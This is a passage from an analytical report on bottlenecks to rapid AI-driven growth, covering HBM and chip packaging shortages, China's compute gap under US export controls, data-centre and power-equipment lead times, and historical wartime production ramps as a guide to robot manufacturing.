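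Packaging is also still in short supply, but less so. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates that TSMC's monthly packaging capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers by the end of 2026, and that the shortfall will shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. Chip lead times have not improved, because buyers are now waiting for memory. Smaller designers may benefit less than these figures suggest. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has reserved 650,000 wafers, about half of the year's packaging output.

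Prices and product changes are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip.

### Why suppliers don't simply build more

Suppliers did not expand years ago to meet this demand, partly because they feared overbuilding. ASML has to hire staff and order parts well before it delivers a machine, and Nordqvist notes that customers can revise their forecasts in the meantime. Demand for equipment depends on how fast chip output grows as well as on its level, so slower growth alone could leave an expanded factory with few orders.

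Buyers can take over some of this risk. Major customers have reportedly offered the memory maker SK Hynix money for new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. This may speed up its expansion, but the company would then have to wait for machines from ASML, whose planned output already falls short of demand.

A second supplier is harder to establish in a small market with one dominant producer. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal became available. The dominant producer could also cut prices until a new refinery failed. Akimitsu argues that private companies won't build refineries to compete with such a producer without government support. If so, better technology alone would not create a second supplier, although a price guarantee might.

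### How a shortage spreads

A chokepoint is a stage served by one or very few suppliers, with no quick replacement. If it fails, the damage depends less on the missing part's price than on whether buyers can do without it. Akimitsu derives the effect of price from a standard result in economics: when an input becomes 1% more expensive, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up one ten-thousandth of the cost of a device, a tenfold rise in its price would make the device only about 0.1% more expensive, but a manufacturer with no gallium couldn't make the device at all.

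Economists have used natural disasters to trace how the loss of a supplier affects other companies, since an earthquake hits some suppliers and spares others regardless of how well they were doing. In the research that Akimitsu reviews, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) found that disasters caused large losses to the customers of damaged suppliers, mainly when the supplier made something specialised and hard to replace. Carvalho and colleagues (2021) followed the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan through the country's supplier links. Customers of the damaged companies lost parts, suppliers of those companies lost orders, and the losses spread to companies with no direct connection to the disaster area. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year.

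These studies measure sudden losses of supply in an economy that otherwise had what it needed. A boom causes shortages more gradually, and buyers can prepare for it. The studies are still relevant to forecasts of rapid growth because they show that companies often can't replace a specialised part even when their income depends on it. They also suggest that a company's list of suppliers can miss a chokepoint further back, since the company may not know who sells to those suppliers.

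How soon a disruption affects chip supply depends on the stage of production it hits. If packaging stopped, deliveries of finished AI chips would end after about two months. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, chipmakers could keep producing with the ones they own, as long as they had spare parts and service, but output would grow more slowly. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) points out that national input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, can show the eventual effect of a shock but not when it will happen.

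### Practical knowledge

A company that buys the equipment must still learn to use it well. One measure of a chip factory's skill is its yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies with none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a die in square centimetres. For example, at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies measuring 6.65 square centimetres have no defect. A factory that reduced the density to 0.05 would get 72%, almost three times as many good dies from the same machines and materials.

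China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, appears to have run into this problem. Its best chip of 2025 had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 2026 model relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the reduction in size would raise the share of dies without defects from 26% to 45%, but each chip would have less silicon for computation.

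Chip software also takes practice to get right. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei had first released its chip software years earlier, in 2018. Nvidia's software has improved because demanding customers keep finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could now do the same for Huawei.

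More intelligence should help here, since improving yield and software largely means finding the causes of faults. AI can already do much of the software work. But a wafer passes through hundreds of steps over several weeks or months before anyone knows whether its chips work. Even if engineers run many wafers at once, a trial that builds on an earlier one has to wait for its results. TSMC and the memory companies also own the most useful records, and they have strong reasons to keep them from a competitor's AI.

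### China as a test case

China has capital, engineers and abundant electricity, but US export controls restrict its access to EUV machines, advanced chips and HBM. It is therefore a test of how far an economy can advance without a few stages of the supply chain.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site holds. They concluded that its computing capacity equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide,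 from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is far below Colossus 2.

Both sites are still growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026, estimates that site's capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By that estimate, Horinger would have 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building should open in late December and raise Horinger's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring the percentage back to 7%.

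National production is a better measure than the size of a single site, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, and it gives an even lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. HBM is the main limit on how many Huawei can make. If it could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

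Imports could therefore change China's position much faster than its own factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

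Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). It is too early to measure the effect. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely.

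China's experience shows how long it takes to rebuild missing stages of a supply chain without help from the companies that already know how. Existing suppliers can usually expand faster, so Huawei's difficulties are a poor guide to how quickly TSMC or SK Hynix could grow. China is also progressing quickly in some areas. Analysts expect its leading memory manufacturer, CXMT, to increase the number of wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On that forecast, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's weaker chips would matter more over those two years, because Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. SMIC probably can't match TSMC's transistor density without EUV machines, and China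 is unlikely to have its own before 2030.

### Ways around a chokepoint

Manufacturers can sometimes replace a scarce material. Batteries without cobalt rose from about 10% of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025, which made cobalt much less of a chokepoint. This worked because a good alternative already existed. Rare-earth magnets have no good alternative, since the usual substitute has about a tenth of their magnetic strength. Manufacturers have instead reduced the amount of rare earths in each product by nearly 30% since 2010. Akimitsu concludes that businesses more often use less of a scarce material than replace it completely. Buyers have also not made the expected switch from copper to aluminium, even though copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much for most of the past five years. Analysts had long expected the switch to happen once copper cost three times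 as much.

Older equipment can also do more than its designers intended. SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips with the generation of machines before EUV by exposing the same layer several times, which makes production slower and more expensive. SMIC's chips are far better than none, but their lower density is a real handicap. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

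Redesign has helped Huawei more. One version of its 2026 chip uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei recommends this version for the stage when an AI model reads a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for a second version, which is better suited to generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that the version without HBM will make up 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, so redesign roughly doubled the number it could make. An AI that was good at engineering could probably find many more changes of this kind.

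Stockpiles can delay the effect of export controls. Chinese companies collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before new controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million that month. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Huawei chips, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Smuggling could replace part of it. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

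### Fast growth despite the chokepoints

The best evidence against the Nautilus essay is the growth of the AI chip industry. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If TSMC meets its target, packaging capacity will have grown about ninefold in the three years to the end of 2026. Computing capacity kept doubling even though nearly every stage of the supply chain had few suppliers and several had shortages. Part of this growth came from better chips, because each new generation does more calculation with the same number of wafers.

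AI companies also took a growing share of existing factories' output, but this source of growth is limited. If they use 12% of advanced logic wafers, they could increase their use only about eightfold before taking all of them. If total production stayed flat and wafers had to provide all of the 3.3-fold yearly growth, they would reach that limit in less than two years. After that, AI chip capacity could grow only as fast as new plants and better designs allowed.

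An economy that doubled all its output every year would not have even this reserve. A chip designer can get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but if every industry had to double its output, none would have steel, machine tools or electricity to spare for the others. The rapid growth of AI chips is therefore good evidence that one favoured product can expand quickly, but much weaker evidence that all products could do so together.

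## How long plants, power and data centres take to build

AI chips can't run without a building that has cooling and a large supply of electricity. The power equipment comes from industries that grow much more slowly than chipmaking, and the building needs land, permits and skilled workers. Data centres are also a good way to see which delays money can shorten, because the largest projects rarely lack funding.

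### The stages of a project

A data centre developer first needs a site and permission to build on it, plus an air-pollution permit if it plans to burn gas there. Contractors then prepare the ground, pour the foundations and put up the shell. They install cooling equipment, wiring, switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) and transformers, which lower the voltage from long-distance lines to a level the site can use. The utility connects the site to the grid, engineers test the systems, and the computers start running, often one hall at a time.

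All this can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to the research company SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The table combines SemiAnalysis's figures with a typical building time from Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) and equipment lead times from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

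| Stage | Time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 8 months scheduled for one air-pollution permit in New Mexico; years if there is a dispute | Design and equipment orders |
| Site work, structure and installation | About two years; 10 to 11 months in one very fast case | Equipment manufacture and grid work |
| Equipment delivery | 44 weeks for switchgear, 128 for power transformers | Permits, site work and structure |
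| Grid connection | 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas | Everything except final testing |
| Testing and opening | Months | Construction of later halls |

A made-up project shows how these stages combine. Suppose the grid has power to spare, permits take 10 months, site work and structure take 10, installation takes 6 and testing takes 2. Together, these stages would take 28 months. But the last two months of installation need a transformer, and one ordered on the first day arrives after 29½ months. The data centre therefore opens after 33½ months, and faster builders would barely change that date because the transformer's delivery is on the critical path.

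If the developer waits for its permits before ordering the transformer, the project takes 43½ months. Ordering early saves ten months, but the developer may then own a transformer it has no site for.

### Chip plants, power stations and power lines

Chip plants take about as long to build as data centres. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

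| Country or region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Even the fastest average is 19 months, and these figures exclude the time needed to get permits before construction starts. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. More recently, TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, while its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years. The comparison is imperfect because the Arizona plant makes more advanced chips, but TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment.

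A large gas power station usually takes two to three years to build once the developer has permits and turbines. Construction times for nuclear reactors vary far more. Japan connected the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to the grid in 1996, a little over three years after pouring the first concrete, while reactors in China commonly take five to seven years. Construction of the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia began in 2013. They were due to open in 2016 and 2017 but opened in 2023 and 2024.

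Transmission lines take even longer, mainly because they cross so many people's land. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Electricity Grids and Secure Energy Transitions* (2023) that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006, began building it in 2023 and allowed about three years for construction.

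Large projects also tend to miss their targets. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power, 16% for fossil-fuel power stations, 8% for transmission and 1% for solar. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. Crews on a solar farm get plenty of practice because they install thousands of identical panels, while the builders of a reactor may never build another. The low figure for transmission is a little misleading, because the measurements start at the decision to build and so leave out most of the years that SunZia spent on permits.

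### How a backlog becomes a wait

The wait for a piece of equipment is roughly the manufacturer's order backlog divided by its yearly output. A factory that makes 10 turbines a year and has orders for 40 will take about four years to deliver a new order, even if each turbine takes only a few months to make.

GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers of gas turbines, had 116 gigawatts under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of these, 53 were firm orders and 63 were reservations of production slots. The company expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter. At that rate, the wait for a new turbine would be 5.8 years, until the spring of 2032.

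The company also plans to raise output to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output stays at 24 in 2029, it would deliver 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, then 20, 24, 24 and 30 from 2027 to 2030, for a total of 108. The remaining 8 would take about three months of 2031. This shortens the wait to 4.8 years, which fits the statement by its chief executive, Scott Strazik, in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

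The estimate is sensitive to both numbers. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter. At that rate, 12 gigawatts a year, the backlog would last almost ten years. But some reservations may lapse, and if half did, the wait would fall to about 3.7 years.

So far the backlog has grown much faster than factory capacity. It was 62 gigawatts in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and grew by 54 gigawatts over the next nine months, equal to more than two and a half years of output at the new rate. By November 2026 the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract at the end of the year, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), on the Russian technology site ServerNews. On the same production schedule, a customer who joined the queue then would wait until January 2032. Despite the expansion, that wait is slightly longer than the one for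 a customer who joined in June.

Buying from a competitor may not help much. Jaffe (2026) put Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's at 35 for its large turbines alone.

### Transformer lead times

Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, published that September, found that large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery. The largest units, which connect power stations to the grid, took 144 weeks. These averages were down from 138 and 148 weeks in the previous quarter. Global Data Center Hub wrote in August 2026 that large power transformers "now average 128 weeks", but its figures for both types match those from the 2025 survey.

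In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the longest wait for high-capacity units at four years. But in June, Knuhtsen and colleagues thought equipment lead times in general had stabilised somewhat over the past year.

Much of the delay is queueing. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives a lead time of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. If manufacturers could still deliver in 50 weeks with a normal order book, about 78 of the 128 weeks are spent waiting for a production slot. More factories could eventually remove that wait, but shortening the other 50 weeks would require better designs or faster manufacturing.

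The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* gives a less convincing comparison. It cites the research firm Sightline Climate for a transformer wait of 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now. The pre-2020 figure is about as long as Wood Mackenzie's average for 2025, when the shortage was severe, so it may refer only to the very largest units. Wood Mackenzie's figures are a better guide to the trend because it repeats its survey and separates types of transformer.

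Some of the worst delays are in small parts, such as bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry high-voltage conductors through a transformer's metal case. In *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, Sonal Patel (2026) reported lead times of two years for bushings. Knuhtsen and colleagues found suppliers quoting three to five years for one specialised type.

### Why manufacturers add capacity slowly

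High prices would normally persuade manufacturers to expand, and prices have risen a lot. POWER, an industry magazine, put the increase for American power transformers at 77% since 2019. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on them had quadrupled. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

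A new factory takes years to build and can run for decades. Suppose one costs $500 million, takes three years to build and earns $100 million a year for as long as the boom lasts. If the boom ends six years after the decision to build, the factory earns $300 million and the owner loses $200 million. The boom has to last eight years for the owner to break even. Now suppose the company spends $150 million on machines for an existing factory, which are ready in one year and earn $50 million a year. The company then breaks even if the boom lasts four years.

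GE Vernova is expanding in roughly this way. It had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026, and Strazik has said that much of the capacity for the 2030 target will fit within its existing sites. Turbine makers have reason to be careful, because they had too many factories for much of the past decade.

Transformer makers have a similar worry. In September 2025 Wood Mackenzie forecast that demand for large transformers would fall by 2 or 3% between 2026 and 2030 as the United States cut its support for renewable energy. It expected the shortage of power-station transformers to shrink from more than 700 units to 140 by 2030. The forecast predates most of the growth in turbine orders, so it may well be too low, but it would have given a manufacturer in 2025 good reason to hesitate to build a factory that would open in 2028.

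Even a manufacturer that is confident of demand can't expand immediately. An executive at Hitachi Energy said in *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (pv magazine, 2026) that the specialised machines for a transformer factory take two to four years to obtain. The company also needs a special grade of steel for the cores, and it must train engineers because many transformers have to be designed for a particular project. Hitachi announced a new plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

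If GE Vernova meets its targets, its output will grow by half in about four years, or 11% a year, while AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Data centre operators can partly close this gap by outbidding other buyers, who still make up about four-fifths of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers.

### The claim that half of US data centres face delay or cancellation

In the spring of 2026 many news outlets reported that nearly half of the data centres planned in the United States faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from a forecast Sightline Climate published in February.

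According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), Sightline counted 140 large projects worldwide that were due to open in 2026, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. It expected 30 to 50% of them to be late. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a large site typically takes more than a year to power up after it gets its permits, so Sightline concluded that many of the projects not yet under construction would miss the deadline. It had found only nine cancellations.

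Bloomberg then used Sightline's data in a 1 April article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Futurism (2026) summarised the figures as 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026, of which only a third was under construction. The Standard reported as fact that nearly half of planned American projects "are being delayed or canceled", although the original forecast was worldwide, covered only one year's openings and gave a range that started at 30%.

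Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the data as well as the headlines. They track construction with satellite images and found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. They argue that Sightline's list contains too many announcements by inexperienced developers, some with no customer, no equipment on order and no permits. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas and said the first 300 megawatts would open in 2026. Satellite images show no sign of work, so it makes little sense to call the project late.

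SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, and most of its evidence is available only to customers. It says its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months for sites that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. Because SemiAnalysis had already discounted developers' optimistic dates, these small changes don't show that developers kept their promises.

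The record for 2025 is more reliable than either forecast. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late and developers quietly rescheduled another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Delays are therefore common, but no good evidence supports the claim that half of American data centres are late or cancelled.

### What still delays projects that have money

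Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $650 billion on AI capacity in 2026, The Standard reported. By October, their capital spending plans for the year totalled as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Several of the remaining delays have little to do with money.

The clearest case is a data centre campus in New Mexico that the developer STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle. The original plan was to generate electricity on the site with two sets of gas turbines. Oracle's side asked for permits for each set to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit above which stricter rules for major sources of pollution apply. State officials calculated that one set could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. The state received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed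 its decision by three months.

In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the federal regulator opened a full review in May. In June Oracle was still telling investors that the campus would be ready in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

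In New Jersey, ordinary construction problems delayed a data centre for the cloud company Nebius. The developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months using prefabricated parts, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer, and satellite images from mid-December 2025 showed that chillers for the second half of the building were still not in place. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

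Another developer, Core Scientific, was late with a site in Denton, Texas. It cited permits, weather and a redesign to suit changes in Nvidia's hardware. Such redesigns are a particular risk when building for AI, because the computers can change before contractors finish the building.

Connecting to the grid is often the longest wait, and speculative projects make it longer. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, while the state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of the data centre demand there as phantom. The engineers who study these requests have a backlog because they must spend time on projects that nobody will build. A new Texas law requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative applications have begun to slow. Such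 requirements could save a serious project more time than a larger budget would.

Buyers can pay for a better place in the queue. Suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10 to 15% in advance to hold a slot, which favours companies with plenty of cash. But each buyer who moves forward pushes another back, so until new capacity opens, the extra spending mostly raises prices and affects who gets the equipment.

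### Ways around the queue

The fastest-built large AI data centre to date is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 in 122 days, by the company's own count. xAI avoided most of the usual stages by reusing an empty factory and running mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. This saved about 20 months compared with the usual two years for a new building. Few sites have both a suitable building and turbines available for immediate use.

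Generating power on site can avoid a wait of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, but developers still have to wait for turbines and, as Oracle found, get permits. Sightline found that only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 would use on-site power alone. Many of the largest plan to combine it with a grid connection. The legal risks can cost less than a delay. ServerNews has reported that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, could face a fine of $6.1 million over a data centre in Mississippi, along with new litigation over gas turbines. That figure does not include the harm to people living near the turbines.

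Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where crews can repeat the same task and bad weather doesn't delay them. It saved DataOne perhaps a year compared with a typical building, far less than the company had hoped. It also requires fewer skilled workers on site, which helps where developers are already paying inflated wages and housing their crews.

Large companies can also order equipment before they need it. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A company with dozens of planned sites can order transformers before it has decided where each one will go, as long as the transformers are similar enough to swap between sites. It can also buy land in many places and abandon the sites where permits prove difficult. Small developers can rarely afford to order equipment early or buy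 land they may not use.

Local goodwill can be surprisingly cheap. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. Such a gift would probably be worth the money even if it sped up a project by only a month or two.

Some American developers have quietly bought transformers and circuit breakers from China, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI is probably one of them. Such purchases may become harder. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports new American restrictions on foreign-made grid equipment, which could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025.

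Governments can shorten the permit stage more than any company can. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany passed a law to speed up the construction of liquefied natural gas terminals, with exemptions from the usual environmental assessment. The first terminal opened in Wilhelmshaven less than ten months after the government announced its plans. Using a ship that already carried the processing equipment also saved time, because the builders needed little more than a jetty and a pipeline. That shortcut would not have been available for a nuclear reactor.

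### How much AI and robots could shorten

AI can already draft permit applications, and a careful check would probably have caught the problem with Oracle's emissions limits before the state did. AI could also summarise 7,155 public comments in minutes. But notice periods and hearings exist to give people time to object, and opponents can use AI to write objections too. Saving a lot of time at this stage would require changing the law.

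Robots could help most with site work and installation. A crew that works 50 hours a week leaves the site idle for the other 118 hours, so robots working at the same pace around the clock could in theory finish in less than a third of the time. The real gain would be smaller because many large projects already run several shifts, and space limits how many workers or robots can work in one room. Concrete also takes time to harden, and engineers commonly judge its strength after 28 days.

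AI could speed up the engineering studies for grid connections and help manufacturers design transformers that fit many sites. It would do less for a factory waiting two to four years for its own machines, unless robots could also build those machines. Software can shorten testing by planning the tests and diagnosing faults quickly, but a cooling system still has to run at full load long enough to show that it doesn't overheat.

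Suppose robots halve the time for site work, structure and installation in the made-up project described at the start. The data centre opens after 32½ months instead of 33½, because it still has to wait for the transformer. If the developer already has a suitable transformer in storage, the project takes 20 months with the robots. If new laws and AI also cut the permits from 10 months to 3, it takes 13 months, about two and a half times as fast as the original. More than half of the total saving comes from having the transformer in storage. That requires no advance in construction, but a company has to be willing to buy the transformer years before it has a use for it.

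## How fast factories can raise output when demand jumps

Robots could help build data centres, but factories would have to make the robots first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could make if demand suddenly jumped. It assumes that robots become able to do most manual work within the next few years. Demand would then be almost unlimited and money would no longer be a constraint, but making the robots would still require factories and parts.

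Denain and Rivière compare robots with products for which demand rose suddenly and sharply, as it can in a war, to see how fast output has grown in practice. They also work out how many factories, workers and parts a given number of robots would need, to see what might limit robot production.

### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and the growth trend since 2022. The last column converts their doubling times into yearly growth.

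| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 1.09-fold |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3-fold |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure, because the trend starts from almost nothing. A company can go from 500 robots a year to 2,000 by renting another workshop, but going from 500,000 to 2 million takes several new factories. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or publicity, so past sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that can do useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers already use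 these machines for inspection and security.

Humanoid robot production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year and forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. It counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). A total of 50,000 would be about three times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

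Other counts differ a lot. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide for the first half, while a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone. 廖 (2026) points out in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the body did not explain its method. Counting robots built instead of robots sold would make too little difference to explain the gap. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. The industry body may be including machines that the other counts leave out.

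Most of these robots still don't do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

### Growth after past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after six shocks. A figure of 2 means output doubled each year, and 1 means it did not grow.

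| Product | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

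Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They write that production of FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. The drone growth figure of 1.32 is much too low for that, but it is close to the trend for drones of all kinds, so it probably describes the whole market.

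Growth was also uneven from year to year, which the averages don't show. American factories built about 330 tanks in 1940, 4,050 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943. Average growth over those three years was 4.47-fold a year, the figure in the table, but output rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and only 1.2-fold in 1943. In 1944 it fell, because the army needed fewer new tanks. Growth in fighter production also slowed, from 3.8-fold in 1941 to 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944.

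Synthetic rubber production started more slowly. The United States made about 8,000 tons in 1941 and 22,000 in 1942, then 230,000 in 1943 and more than 700,000 in 1944. Japan had cut off most of the natural supply by early 1942, so the United States needed synthetic rubber immediately, but it first had to build the chemical plants. The delay between committing resources to a new plant and the plant's first useful output is a construction lag.

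### Why some wartime factories were faster

Tank production could rise early because car and locomotive companies already had machine tools, suppliers and workers who knew how to assemble heavy vehicles. Chrysler broke ground on a tank plant near Detroit in September 1940 and delivered its first tank the following April. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, which freed more factories and steel.

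Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, but did not reach the planned rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Ford had equipped the plant with expensive metal dies, as it would for a car, but the air force kept changing the design. The plant was also far from where most workers lived, and there was little housing nearby.

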